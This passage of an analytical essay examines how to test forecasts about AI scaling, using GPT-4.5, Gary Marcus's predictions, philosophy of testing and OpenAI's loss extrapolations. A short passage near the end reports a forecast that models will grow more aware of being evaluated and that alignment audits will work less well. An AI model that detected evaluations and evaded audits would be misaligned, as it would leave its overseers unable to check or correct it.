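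Mayo mainly objects that the likelihood ratio leaves out how people arrived at their hypotheses and data. She cites the statistician George Barnard, who pointed out that any hypothesis has a rival on which "things just had to turn out the way they actually did". The rival gives the observation a probability of 1, so no other hypothesis can have a higher likelihood. After GPT-4.5, anyone could propose that scaling was always going to produce one more leap after GPT-3 and then no more. That hypothesis fits the results perfectly, but only because it was derived from them.

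Selecting the data similarly weakens the support that a correct prediction gives a theory. Mayo (2018) describes two researchers in a cancer treatment programme at Duke University who had developed a model meant to predict which chemotherapy would work for each patient. More than 100 patients signed up for trials. A student who raised the alarm said the researchers had removed over half the samples and kept the ones that fitted best. When researchers elsewhere kept the training and test data separate, the model's predictions were no better than chance.

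Marcus and his co-author Ernest Davis also selected their data when they criticised GPT-3, but they did so openly. They first tried their questions on a game that ran on a version of the model, then dropped those it answered reasonably and kept no record of them. This was a fair way to show that GPT-3 still made mistakes, but it could not show how often it made them or whether they were becoming rarer.

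Mayo also objects that a likelihood ratio compares only the hypotheses someone has chosen. One white swan refutes "All swans are black", so the ratio favouring "90% of swans are white" over it is infinite. But the swan hardly tests the 90% figure, because 30% or 60% would also explain it. Similarly, GPT-4.5 strongly favours "Systems that predict words will never understand" over "Every larger model is a leap", but it does little to rule out a third possibility, that the scaling law holds and ten times the compute brings a modest gain. Mayo doesn't direct this objection at Bayesian reasoning in general, which can consider all the hypotheses at once.

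### Meehl on predicting only a direction

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967) that most psychological theories predict only that one group will score higher than another, and that such predictions are too easy to get right. He and David Lykken had data on more than 55,000 high school seniors in Minnesota, covering 45 variables such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking. They found a statistically significant relationship in 91% of the pairs of variables. If any two groups differ at least slightly on almost everything, even a worthless theory will predict the direction of a difference correctly about half the time.

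Better measurement makes the problem worse. A small, noisy study may miss a tiny difference that a large, precise one will find, so a worthless theory's chance of success rises towards a half. In physics, better measurement makes the test harder to pass, because the theory predicts a number and there is less room for error around it. Meehl compared the psychologists' successes to a theory of weather that correctly predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April. In a later version, the theory predicts which seven days in April will be rainy. There are about two million ways to choose seven days out of 30, so success would be hard to attribute to luck.

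Directional forecasts about scaling are even easier to get right than Meehl's. The forecast that each step will reduce loss by less than the last follows from the power law itself. The forecast that the next model will be better is nearly certain to come true, because companies seldom release a worse flagship. GPT-4.5 fulfilled both, so skeptics and supporters of scaling could both claim success.

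A forecast of the loss is more like a prediction in physics. Suppose that someone with no theory would have considered every loss from 0.80 to 0.91 equally likely for GPT-4.5. A forecast of 0.875, give or take 0.03, would have had a 55% chance of coming true by luck. With a margin of 0.005, the chance would have been only 9%.

Meehl did not think scientists should drop a theory at its first failure. A passage quoted in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025) says that it is rational to defend a theory by adjusting auxiliary assumptions only if it already has "money in the bank", meaning that it has correctly predicted things that would otherwise be a "damn strange coincidence". The scaling law had some support of this kind by 2025, because GPT-4's loss had landed on a curve fitted to much smaller models. This gave optimists some reason to look for other explanations of GPT-4.5's reception.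 But the GPT-4 result supported the claim about loss, and that support doesn't automatically extend to OpenAI's promise that each order of magnitude of compute would bring novel capabilities.

### Two forecasts by Marcus

Marcus took a risk in March 2022 when he suggested that deep learning might be near its limits, since many people expected another leap. But he did not say when the limits would show, and a year later GPT-4 was a leap. Shortly before GPT-4.5's release, he wrote in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that he had been "agnostic" in 2022 about how many more leaps there would be.

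Because the theory doesn't say when scaling will break, GPT-4.5 doesn't support it much, just as GPT-4 didn't count much against it. Suppose a theory says only that scaling will break at one of the next four models, with equal chances for each. The chance that it breaks at the next one is then 25%. With the same invented figures as before, a disappointing launch is 67.5% likely if the theory is true (a quarter of 90% plus three quarters of 60%), compared with 60% if no break is coming. A disappointing launch would therefore raise a 30% belief in the theory to only about 33%.

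Marcus made a clearer forecast in February 2025, when he named the model and said it was unlikely to meet high expectations. But The Information had reported three months earlier that OpenAI's own employees found the gain small. By February, even a firm believer in the scaling law might have put the chance of a disappointing launch at 90%, and a sceptic at 95%. On those figures, the launch would raise someone's confidence in the sceptical view from 30% to 31%. Most of the evidence came from the November report, and someone who became more sceptical then should not have counted it again in February. The forecast also fails Mayo's requirement, because it would probably have come true even if Marcus's view of neural networks was wrong.

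### Which theory earns the credit

Even a severe test of the forecast might not have tested the theory behind it. In *Response to Ben Recht’s post (“What is Statistics’ Purpose?”)* (2024), Mayo argues that showing that an effect is real does not establish a theory that would explain it. A drug trial may show that patients recover faster without showing that the manufacturer is right about how the drug works. If GPT-4.5 did fall short, several theories could explain why.

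Marcus's theory is much older than GPT-4.5. In *‘Not on the Best Path’*, he explained it to Hoffmann with an experiment he had reported in 1998. He trained small neural networks to repeat the number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks could repeat even numbers that weren't in their training data, but they systematically failed on odd ones. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the networks had never needed to produce a final 1. Given 7 (111), such a network may well output 6 (110). Someone who had understood the instruction "repeat the number" would not make that mistake.

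Marcus concluded that neural networks are good at interpolating between examples they have seen but poor at extrapolating beyond them. He thinks this is still true of large language models, and cites work by Apple researchers who found that models fail on problems far enough from their training data. He also mentions river-crossing puzzles, in which a model's solution may resemble the right one but include an absurd twist. In his view, the models have no real representation of what a man or a boat is.

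This theory predicts persistent errors on unfamiliar problems, but not a bend in the loss curve. Developers measure loss on unseen text that closely resembles the training text, so a model could keep lowering its loss by interpolating better. In the 1998 experiment, more training might have made the networks steadily better at new even numbers while they kept failing at odd ones.

A shortage of good data does predict the bend, because the scaling law assumes that data grows along with the model.

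| Theory | Errors on unfamiliar problems | Loss of larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training data | Persist at any size | No prediction |
| Good training data is running short | No definite prediction | Above the curve until better data arrives |
| The scaling law holds, and abilities improve with loss | Become rarer as models grow | On the curve |

If GPT-4.5's loss was above the scaling curve, that should count mainly as evidence for the theory that training data was scarce. OpenAI's team named data as the bottleneck, and Ilya Sutskever had based his forecast about pre-training on the limited supply of text. Marcus could have been right that gains would shrink even if his theory didn't explain why.

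The best-known figure for GPT-4.5's hallucinations gives Marcus's theory less support than it seems to, because it comes from SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts. A model can't recall a fact that wasn't in its training data, however well it generalises. Inventing an answer instead of declining to answer is a serious fault, but a different one from failing to apply a rule to a new case.

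A better test would compare familiar problems with unfamiliar ones that require the same rule. Suppose a small model solves 60% of the familiar problems and 20% of the unfamiliar ones. If a much larger model trained on the same kinds of data solved 90% and 25%, Marcus's theory would have passed a test it could easily have failed. If it solved 90% and 80%, the result would be evidence against the theory.

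Later results in mathematics also count against a strong version of the theory. Levent Alpöge and Claude produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams reported in November 2026, and no earlier proof existed for any model to have read. But Claude also had post-training and Alpöge's guidance, so the result is much stronger evidence about that combination than about pre-training alone.

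### Does it matter that the forecast came first?

Marcus often stresses that he made the forecast first. Suppose another critic had said nothing until March 2025 and then used the same theory to explain GPT-4.5. Philosophers have long debated whether the evidence supports the theory less in such a case. They usually frame the question as prediction versus accommodation, where accommodation means designing a hypothesis to fit data one already has.

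The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* gives an example from the philosopher Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the results and predicts that the next will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results in advance, including heads for the last, and gets the first 99 right. Both now hold the same theory, but most people would trust only the second person. Maher's explanation is that this person probably has a reliable method, because the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹. John Maynard Keynes thought that timing made no difference in itself. In his view, people who predict successfully usually had good reasons for their theory beforehand, and those reasons make the theory more credible.

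Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain when it helps to know whether a theory came before or after the data that support it. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor forms her theory from part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees all the data before forming hers. Real data contain random errors, so Annie may have overfitted, meaning that her theory follows the errors as well as the underlying pattern and therefore predicts new data badly even though it fits the old data very well.

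If Penny's and Annie's theories are both formulas, there is a way to check for this without asking who saw what. A standard measure, the Akaike information criterion, scores a family of curves as

score = ln P(data | best-fitting curve) − k

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose that Penny's family of curves has three parameters and its best curve gives the data a log probability of −12, while Annie's has eight parameters and reaches −9. Annie's curve fits better, but Penny's score is −15 and Annie's is −17, so we should expect Penny's to predict new data more accurately. Once we know the scores, it makes no difference that Penny made a prediction. If we can't inspect the theories, her success is a reason to think that she did not overfit.

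Scaling laws are formulas with a few parameters, so anyone with the data can check them for overfitting, no matter when the researchers fitted them. Nobody can check a claim like "Deep learning is hitting a wall" this way, because it has no explicit parameters. For that kind of claim, a clear forecast made before the bad news would matter a great deal, because we have few other ways to tell whether the forecaster is adjusting the theory to fit events.

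The philosopher John Worrall argues that data used to set one of a theory's free parameters don't support the theory's core. In Marcus's forecast, the number of leaps still to come is such a parameter. Marcus admitted before GPT-4.5's release that his 2022 essay had not specified "one more giant-across-the-board leap and no more", but wrote that "that's what we have gotten". He had therefore used the record after GPT-3 to set the number at one. That record would support the idea of a wall only if there were independent evidence that a wall existed.

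Explaining data afterwards also has an advantage. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that nobody can have manipulated data to fit a hypothesis that did not yet exist. This matters for AI companies because they both make forecasts and produce the data used to test them. A company that has publicly promised a certain benchmark score has a motive to train its model for that benchmark. OpenAI had no motive to make GPT-4.5 look bad, so sceptics who cite its unflattering scores have good reason to trust the scores themselves.

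### Failures that the next model fixed

Marcus has criticised one model after another, so his overall record should count for more than any single episode. In 2022 Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that this record followed a cycle in which a company releases an impressive model, and somebody, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks it fails and says they require true intelligence. A few months or years later, a bigger model can do those tasks, and the critics find slightly less trivial ones. GPT-4 later continued the pattern, and *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that it succeeded at 15 of Marcus's problems that had exposed failures in GPT-3.

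Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that Alexander's argument was true but incomplete. He accepted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but thought that they still lacked models of the world. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Since both men thought the outcome almost certain, they could have learned very little from it about who was right.

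Alexander also denied that the failures so far were evidence of a dead end. In a comparison he himself called irresponsible, he put GPT-3 at about a thousand times smaller than the human brain and GPT-2 at about a hundred thousand times smaller. If scaling works, small systems should reason badly and larger ones less badly, and that is what people had seen. Marcus complained in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that Alexander had described him as claiming that the failures "prove" a dead end, and Alexander's post now says "provide evidence" instead. The new wording is fairer, but Marcus would still have to explain why such failures were more likely if language models were a dead end than if they were just too small.

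Alexander thought scaling would probably not be enough to reach human-level AI. He gave a 40% chance that human-level AI would arrive without any further paradigm shift, and a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning.

Failures that a later model fixes are better evidence than newly found ones, because Marcus's and Alexander's theories lead to different expectations about them. Suppose the next model has a 20% chance of solving a given problem on Marcus's theory and a 70% chance on Alexander's. Each solved problem then favours Alexander by 3.5 to 1. Multiplying this ratio for 15 solved problems gives odds of more than 100 million to one, which is far too high because the problems resemble one another, and a model that solves one will probably solve several. Marcus had also published many of his examples, so GPT-4 may have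 seen them in training, and on his theory a network should do well on anything close to its training data. New, unpublished problems of the same kind would be a much better test.

A forecaster who predicts before every new model that scaling will hit a wall will eventually be right. If each launch has a 20% chance of disappointing people even though the scaling law holds, the chance that at least one of five launches disappoints is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Judging the forecaster's theory therefore requires counting the misses along with the hit. The same applies to optimists who predict a large improvement every time and cite only GPT-3 and GPT-4.

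### How Marcus scores himself

In February 2025, Marcus assessed five themes of his 2022 essay and judged that he had been right on all of them. He wrote that pure scaling had not led to AGI, that newer systems used some of the symbolic techniques he had recommended, and that there had been only one more huge advance. He also wrote that hallucinations and reasoning errors persisted and that companies with similar models were now competing on price.

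The points about hallucinations and reasoning errors are strong, because both problems were in the essay and both persisted. The point about price competition is weaker as a forecast from 2022, because Marcus says he did not really spell it out until late 2023 and early 2024. His example of a symbolic technique is the rule-based reward that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to check some of its R1 model's answers during training. That is a much looser sense of "hybrid" than a system that reasons with explicit symbols. Marcus concedes that the essay failed to anticipate how well a system like OpenAI's research tool Deep Research might work.

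His summaries have also become firmer. In 2022 he wrote that the field "may" already be running into limits. By February 2025 his X profile, quoted in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, read "Warned everyone in 2022 that scaling would run out." Two months later, after Meta's Llama 4 disappointed many people, Marcus (2025) wrote in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason* that scaling "has run out (like I said it would)".

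He cited as evidence a post on X which said that even a non-reasoning model with 2 trillion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, was no better than smaller reasoning models. That comparison shows the value of reasoning. To show that scaling had stopped helping, he would have needed to compare Llama 4 with a smaller model that had similar post-training. OpenAI's later losses also count against his claim if he meant that more pre-training could bring no further improvement.

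### Updating on success and on failure

If a successful launch would have lowered someone's belief that the scaling law had broken, a disappointing one has to raise it. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* applies this rule to people who came to expect human-level AI soon because of scaling. It argues that if they now think pre-training has stalled, they should expect human-level AI considerably later, though not as late as they did before scaling began to work. A commenter objected that GPT-4.5 had only about three times the compute of some of the models people were comparing it with. Developers were planning for over a hundred times more, so GPT-4.5's results are weak evidence about what an increase of that size would achieve.

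The essay compares the rule to Newton's third law and says the updates should be equal and opposite. They are equal only if success and failure were equally likely beforehand. In the example at the start of this section, a disappointing launch had a 69% chance and raised the belief by 9 points, while a successful launch had a 31% chance and would have lowered it by 20 points. Each change multiplied by its probability is about 6 points, so the two cancel out. They have to cancel, because someone who expected the evidence to raise their belief on average should have raised it already.

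Optimists can therefore treat a success as more informative than a failure without contradicting themselves. Meehl said that investigators who welcome a theory's successes but won't necessarily give it up when it fails are playing "heads I win, tails you lose". Mayo answers in *Heads I win, tails you lose?* that a test may have had little chance of detecting a real effect. If the astronomers of 1919 had seen no shift in the stars' positions, they could rightly have blamed how hard such a small shift is to measure. She concludes that a failure need not count against the theory at all. On the Bayesian calculation, though, it must count against the theory at least a little if a success would have counted in its favour.

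An optimist who became more confident after GPT-3 or GPT-4 can therefore give GPT-4.5 a small weight as evidence, but not zero. In *Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern admits being surprised in 2020 that GPT-3 did not run into diminishing or negative returns. Anyone who counted that result as evidence for scaling would have had to count such returns as evidence against it.

Sceptics have the same obligation. Suppose the person in the example, who now thinks it 39% likely that the scaling law has broken, learns in November 2026 that OpenAI's loss has fallen far below GPT-4.5's. Better methods could have caused such a fall even if the law had broken, so suppose the fall was 40% likely in that case and 80% likely if the law held. The person's 39% should then drop to about 24%, lower than before GPT-4.5 came out.

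## How to state a scaling claim so that it can fail

A result should change someone's belief in a claim only if the claim makes that result more or less probable. "Scaling still works" and "scaling is hitting a wall" are too vague to show which results they make more or less probable. A forecaster who wants a fair test has to specify seven things before anyone knows the result.

| What to fix | Example | Why the test needs it |
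|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Pre-training loss per character | Otherwise the forecaster can choose between loss, scores and usefulness afterwards |
| Test data | Named files written after the training data | A model may have memorised older text, and rankings can depend on the text |
| Range of compute | 10 to 100 times GPT-4's | Otherwise the wall or the leap can always lie at the next size up |
| What stays constant | Algorithm, data mix, post-training | Otherwise a better method can pass for scaling, or bad data for a wall |
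| Error band | 0.01 either way | No model lands exactly on a curve |
| Deadline | 31 December 2027 | Otherwise a failed forecast is only "early" |
| Judge | An outside evaluator who can see the data | Otherwise forecasters grade themselves |

What should stay constant depends on the claim. Training small and large models with the same algorithm and data mix tests the effect of compute. If the developer is free to improve both, a success shows that the developer made progress, but not that compute was the cause. For the capability claim, the data seem to matter most. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to capability as long as the pre-training data stay fixed, even if the models differ in size, architecture and tokenizer.

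A scaling claim should also specify the unit of loss, because loss per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, the LessWrong user Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models each give a 1,000-character file a total negative log probability of 200. If one splits the file into 250 tokens and the other into 290, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.69, although they predicted the file equally well. Both have a loss of 0.20 per character.

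The choice of text used to measure loss can reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues re-examined models that other researchers had trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, the RedPajama models did better at a given loss when loss was measured on web text, but the C4 models did better when it was measured on computer code.

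OpenAI measures loss on code, and Toby Ord has objected that recent models' training focuses more on code, which could make their results look better than they should. Ivanov found that this made little difference for 19 open models, whose losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection were strongly correlated. That is reassuring, though OpenAI's training data may differ from that of the open models.

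The error band should be narrow enough to exclude a rival forecast. A power law through GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicts a loss for GPT-4.5 of about 0.875 or about 0.84, depending on how much compute GPT-3.5 used. With a band of 0.01 either way, the two forecasts can't both be right. With a band of 0.05, the measured loss of 0.876 would confirm both, as well as a forecast of no improvement over GPT-4o.

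### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss

The best early example of such a forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Training runs of GPT-4's size are too expensive for much trial and error, so OpenAI developed methods that behaved predictably as models grew. It trained small models with the same methodology as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and measured their loss on internal code that was not in the training set. It then related loss to compute with the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, in which b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after GPT-4's run began, without using any partial results, and reports that it predicted the final loss "with high accuracy".

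An invented example shows how this works. Suppose three small models have the following losses, with compute measured relative to the large model.

| Compute | Loss |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 2.262 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.796 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.502 |
| 1 | ? |

Under the power law, each hundredfold increase in compute shrinks the reducible loss by the same factor. The losses here fit that pattern only if the floor is about 1.00. The reducible losses are then 1.262, 0.796 and 0.502, each 0.63 times the one before. Reaching the large model takes two more hundredfold increases in compute, so its reducible loss should be 0.502 × 0.63², or about 0.20, and its total loss about 1.20.

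Extrapolation magnifies small errors. If the third model's loss had been 1.512 instead of 1.502, the same calculation would give a floor of 1.07 and a forecast of 1.23, so an error of 0.01 in one small model's loss would shift the forecast by 0.03. Using more small models makes the forecast less sensitive to any one of them. According to Ferbach and colleagues, OpenAI's models covered about ten orders of magnitude of compute.

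The forecast was a demanding test of the loss claim because it extrapolated by a factor of at least 10,000 from the largest model used to make it. Rival curves that almost coincide after a tenfold extrapolation can be far apart after a 10,000-fold one. But OpenAI published the forecast together with the result, gave no error band and judged the forecast's success itself. Outsiders have to trust that OpenAI made the forecast when it says it did, and they can't know whether it would have published a failed one.

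OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's programming ability, with weaker results. It measured this by the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average negative logarithm of the pass rate fell roughly as a power law in compute. Before GPT-4's training ended, it recorded its predictions, which it based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

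The method needs problems that small models solve at least occasionally, because it uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows an accurate prediction for one group and describes the others as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The method worked for abilities that small models already had to some degree, but it could not test claims about novel capabilities, which concern problems those models never solve.

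The same report gives an example of a trend that reversed. The Hindsight Neglect task tests whether a model judges a gamble by its odds instead of its outcome. Earlier models did worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well. Anyone who had extrapolated from the earlier scores would have predicted that GPT-4 would do even worse.

In 2024, Meta forecast its largest Llama 3 model's score on a set of science questions in two steps. It used compute to predict the model's loss on the correct answers, then used that loss to predict the score. The forecast extrapolated over four orders of magnitude and was only slightly too low. Meta also reported its forecast after it had the result. OpenAI has not published a forecast of this kind for GPT-4.5, even after the fact.

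### Why scores are harder to forecast than loss

A forecast of a benchmark score usually relies on two relationships, one between compute and loss and another between loss and the score. The second is often steep. Suppose that on a multiple-choice test with four options, the score depends on loss L as follows:

score = 25% + 75% / (1 + e^(100(L − 0.85)))

A model with a loss of 0.85 scores 62.5%. At a loss of 0.84 it scores about 80%, and at 0.86 about 45%. A forecast that is within 0.01 of the actual loss can therefore miss the score by about 17 points in either direction.

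The curve is also hard to find in advance. At a loss of 0.90, the score is only 25.5%, and at higher losses it is even closer to the 25% expected from guessing. A researcher who has tested only models with losses of 0.90 or higher sees a flat line and can't tell whether scores will start to rise at 0.85, at 0.75 or never.

Lourie and colleagues tested whether scores were predictable on 46 tasks from an earlier study. They counted a task as predictable if its score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, and only 18 tasks (39%) met that standard. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, had no trend or were too noisy to show a clear pattern.

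The details of a test also mattered. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another that offered fewer answer choices and differed in other ways. A small change in the test could therefore decide whether a prediction made several years ahead turns out to be right.

The tasks outside the 39% may still be predictable in principle. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one of the studies because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, and a trend appeared when the range was wider. Lourie and colleagues say that better methods of measurement and estimation may overcome the problem. Forecasters can also average over many tasks. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that broad averages follow smoother curves than single tasks do. But a forecast of an average doesn't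 show which abilities a model will have.

Hu and colleagues, three of whom wrote the 2025 study, tried to improve the forecasts by training a small neural network to make them. They suspected that the average loss hides useful information, because two models can have the same average but differ in which tokens they predict well. Their network therefore receives the probabilities a model gave to each of 256,000 tokens, along with the model's earlier scores. They trained it on data from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters.

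When Hu and colleagues tested the network on other runs, its predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points over 66 tasks. The usual method, which fits a curve like the one above to each task, was off by 3.56 points, even though they gave it the true future loss. The network's uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, with ranges that should have contained 80% of the results containing 77.6%.

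An average error of two points on these tasks is impressive, but it doesn't mean that anyone could have forecast GPT-4.5's abilities that accurately before OpenAI trained it. The network forecasts the rest of a training run from the first 20%, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss without any of GPT-4's results. The largest model in the tests had 12 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-4 is thought to have. Many of the scores also barely varied. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the training data gave an error of 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the network.

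One comparison in the paper bears on whether loss is a good guide to ability. Hu and colleagues also trained one version of the network on earlier scores alone and another on earlier scores plus the average probability a model gave to the correct token. On eight of the ten main benchmarks, the network did worse with the average than without it, though adding the full set of token probabilities helped. According to Weights & Biases' summary, the GPT-4.5 team thought that small improvements in loss can bring disproportionately large changes in behaviour. That may be true, but it can't be used to predict a particular change without a curve relating loss to behaviour.

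### Curves that can bend

If a plain power law doesn't fit, researchers can use a more flexible formula. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a curve that consists of several power laws joined by smooth bends:

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

Here y is a loss or score, x is compute or another quantity that grows, and ∏ multiplies together one factor for each bend. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ sets its initial slope. For each bend, dᵢ gives its position, cᵢ the change in slope, and fᵢ its sharpness. With no bends, the formula is an ordinary power law with three constants. Each bend adds three more, so a curve with one bend has six constants and a curve with three bends has twelve.

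A broken power law has extra constants that let it describe sudden jumps and scores that get worse before they improve, which a plain power law can't do. But Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough segments their formula can fit any smooth curve, so the claim that performance follows some broken power law rules out almost nothing.

In an earlier invented example, a power law predicted a loss of 1.794 at a hundred times the original compute and 1.708 at a thousand times. Suppose a developer trains the thousandfold model and measures 1.78, which is far enough from the prediction to refute the curve. An analyst who sees this result can use it to draw a new curve, adding a bend near a hundredfold compute and flattening the slope after it so that the curve passes exactly through 1.78.

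A forecast can include a bend if the forecaster specifies it before the test. A sceptic who expects a wall could publish a curve that bends at a hundredfold increase in compute, give all six constants, and predict a loss of 1.78 at a thousandfold increase. A measured loss of 1.71 would then refute that forecast as clearly as 1.78 would refute the plain law. The forecaster should publish the formula, the number of bends and the fitted constants, with a date, to prevent later adjustments.

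Caballero and colleagues tested whether their flexible formula could predict new results as well as fit old ones. They fit each curve to smaller models or data sets, then tested it on larger, held-out ones. Of the formulas they compared, theirs extrapolated best on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks, compared with 14% and 10% for the next best.

These tests still differ from forecasts because the larger results already existed and the researchers knew what kinds of curve they had to explain. They also can't reveal a sharp bend well beyond the fitted data. Only such a bend mattered in the dispute over GPT-4.5, because Marcus expected a wall that earlier models had not clearly shown.

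*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several quantities at once, such as model size, amount of data, number of training steps and the settings of the training algorithm. One building block of its formula, with two quantities and one bend, has seven constants, and the full formula combines several blocks. The paper again reports that its formula extrapolates to held-out results better than other formulas.

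The paper argues that taking more relevant quantities into account never makes predictions worse. In information theory, that is correct when the true relationship between the quantities is known. But a researcher who has to estimate the relationship from a limited number of training runs can predict worse with more constants, because some of them will fit random errors. The held-out results are therefore better evidence for the formula than this argument.

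Outsiders can apply the same discipline to trends over time. When Epoch AI investigated whether AI progress had sped up, it fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. This guards against adding bends to a curve just because they improve the fit, but only new models can show whether the best curve will continue to hold.

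### Two forecasts about GPT-4.5, rewritten

Marcus's forecast of diminishing returns and OpenAI's promise that each order of magnitude of compute brings novel capabilities could both have been stated in testable form. The versions below are stricter than anything either side wrote, and their thresholds are only suggestions.

| | Sceptical claim: worse than the curve | Optimistic claim: novel capabilities |
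|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Pre-training loss | Number of tasks on which the score rises from below 10% to above 50% |
| Test data | OpenAI's held-out code | 50 unpublished tasks, chosen by the judge, with at least 100 questions each |
| Compute | Ten times GPT-4's | Ten times GPT-4's |
| Held constant | The algorithm and data mix of the small models behind the curve | Algorithm, data mix and post-training, the same for a smaller comparison model with GPT-4's compute |
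| Claim passes if | Loss is more than 0.015 above the curve | At least five tasks qualify |
| Claim fails if | Loss is 0.015 above the curve or less | Four tasks or fewer qualify |
| Deadline | 31 March 2025 | 31 March 2025 |
| Judge | An evaluator with access to OpenAI's losses and compute | An evaluator with access to both models |

Each claim also needs a rule for missing data. If OpenAI refuses to share its figures, the judge should declare the test void and not count the refusal as evidence for either side.

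The sceptical claim has one threshold, so it either passes or fails on any measured loss. If Marcus objected that he cared about reliability, not loss, he would need to choose a different quantity and could no longer cite a bend in the scaling law as confirmation. If the sceptical claim failed, the optimistic claim could still be false, because a model can match the loss predicted by the curve without acquiring any of the 50 abilities.

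The optimistic claim includes a comparison model so that OpenAI can't credit scaling with gains that came from better post-training. The long tests reduce the role of luck, since one answer on a 30-problem test such as the AIME moves the score by more than three percentage points.

Outsiders still can't tell whether the sceptical claim holds, because the answer depends on how much more compute GPT-4 used than GPT-3.5. On the rough curves through those two models, the claim fails if GPT-4 used a hundred times as much and holds if it used ten times as much. OpenAI could probably settle the question by fitting a curve to its own small training runs, as it did for GPT-4.

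GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the AIME problems in OpenAI's launch table, so AIME would have met the optimistic claim's starting condition, but GPT-4.5 solved only 36.7% and would have missed the 50% mark. GPT-4o scored at least 10% on every other test in the table. These scores fall far short of supporting the claim, but they don't refute it, because OpenAI had not chosen the tests to look for new abilities.

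### Pachocki's forecasts

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has since made forecasts that are still open. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim, he writes that "we should expect further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2, compared with 2.40 for GPT-4.5.

The forecast gives a quantity and a range, which is more than Altman or Marcus offered before GPT-4.5. It sets no deadline, but it doesn't strictly need one, because it is conditional on loss reaching a certain level. At the 2026 rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured, loss would take about five to six months to fall from 0.76, where OpenAI's major results in mathematics began, to this window. At the earlier rate, it would take about three to four years.

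As worded, the forecast doesn't specify an outcome precisely enough for any result to refute it. Pachocki adds that he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. If a model with a loss of 0.69 does something remarkable, people can count that as a success, and if it doesn't, they can say that nobody has found the right test.

A success might also have little to do with the window. If AI models gain important abilities every few months anyway, a new one will probably appear around the time OpenAI reaches a loss of 0.70. To connect the ability with the loss, OpenAI would need to show that a model with the same post-training but a higher loss, say 0.74, lacks it. Otherwise the cause could be reinforcement learning, which accounted for much of o3's lead over GPT-4o.

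Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear where on OpenAI's scale is a fair criticism of the capability claim. Outsiders could hardly have made such predictions, because OpenAI had not published the scale, but its own staff could have. One document dated before the results, naming an ability and the loss at which it later appeared, would be enough to refute Yudkowsky's remark. Pachocki's admission suggests that OpenAI still can't make such predictions, so nobody can yet use the loss chart to predict what the next model will be able to do.

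A testable version doesn't have to name every ability. Pachocki could publish 20 tasks that no OpenAI model with a loss of 0.76 or more can do. He could then predict that the first model with a loss of 0.70 or less will do at least five of them within six months of its training, while the comparison model does no more than one.

The same passage contains a more definite forecast that has attracted less attention. Pachocki expects today's main methods of alignment auditing, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, to work less well. He also expects models to become more aware that they are being evaluated or trained. Researchers can already measure both to some extent, so this forecast could fail. However, he predicts only a direction, and a number would make the forecast a much better test.

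Pachocki's other forecast is about how fast methods will improve. According to overfeed.news, he writes that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pre-training, comparable to what AI has brought in mathematics, could "conceivably" come "as soon as 2027". Lorica explains that AI would contribute to these discoveries. Pachocki commits to almost nothing by saying "conceivably", since an event can be conceivable and never happen. "As soon as" gives the earliest date but no latest one, so a 2027 without such advances would not count against the forecast.

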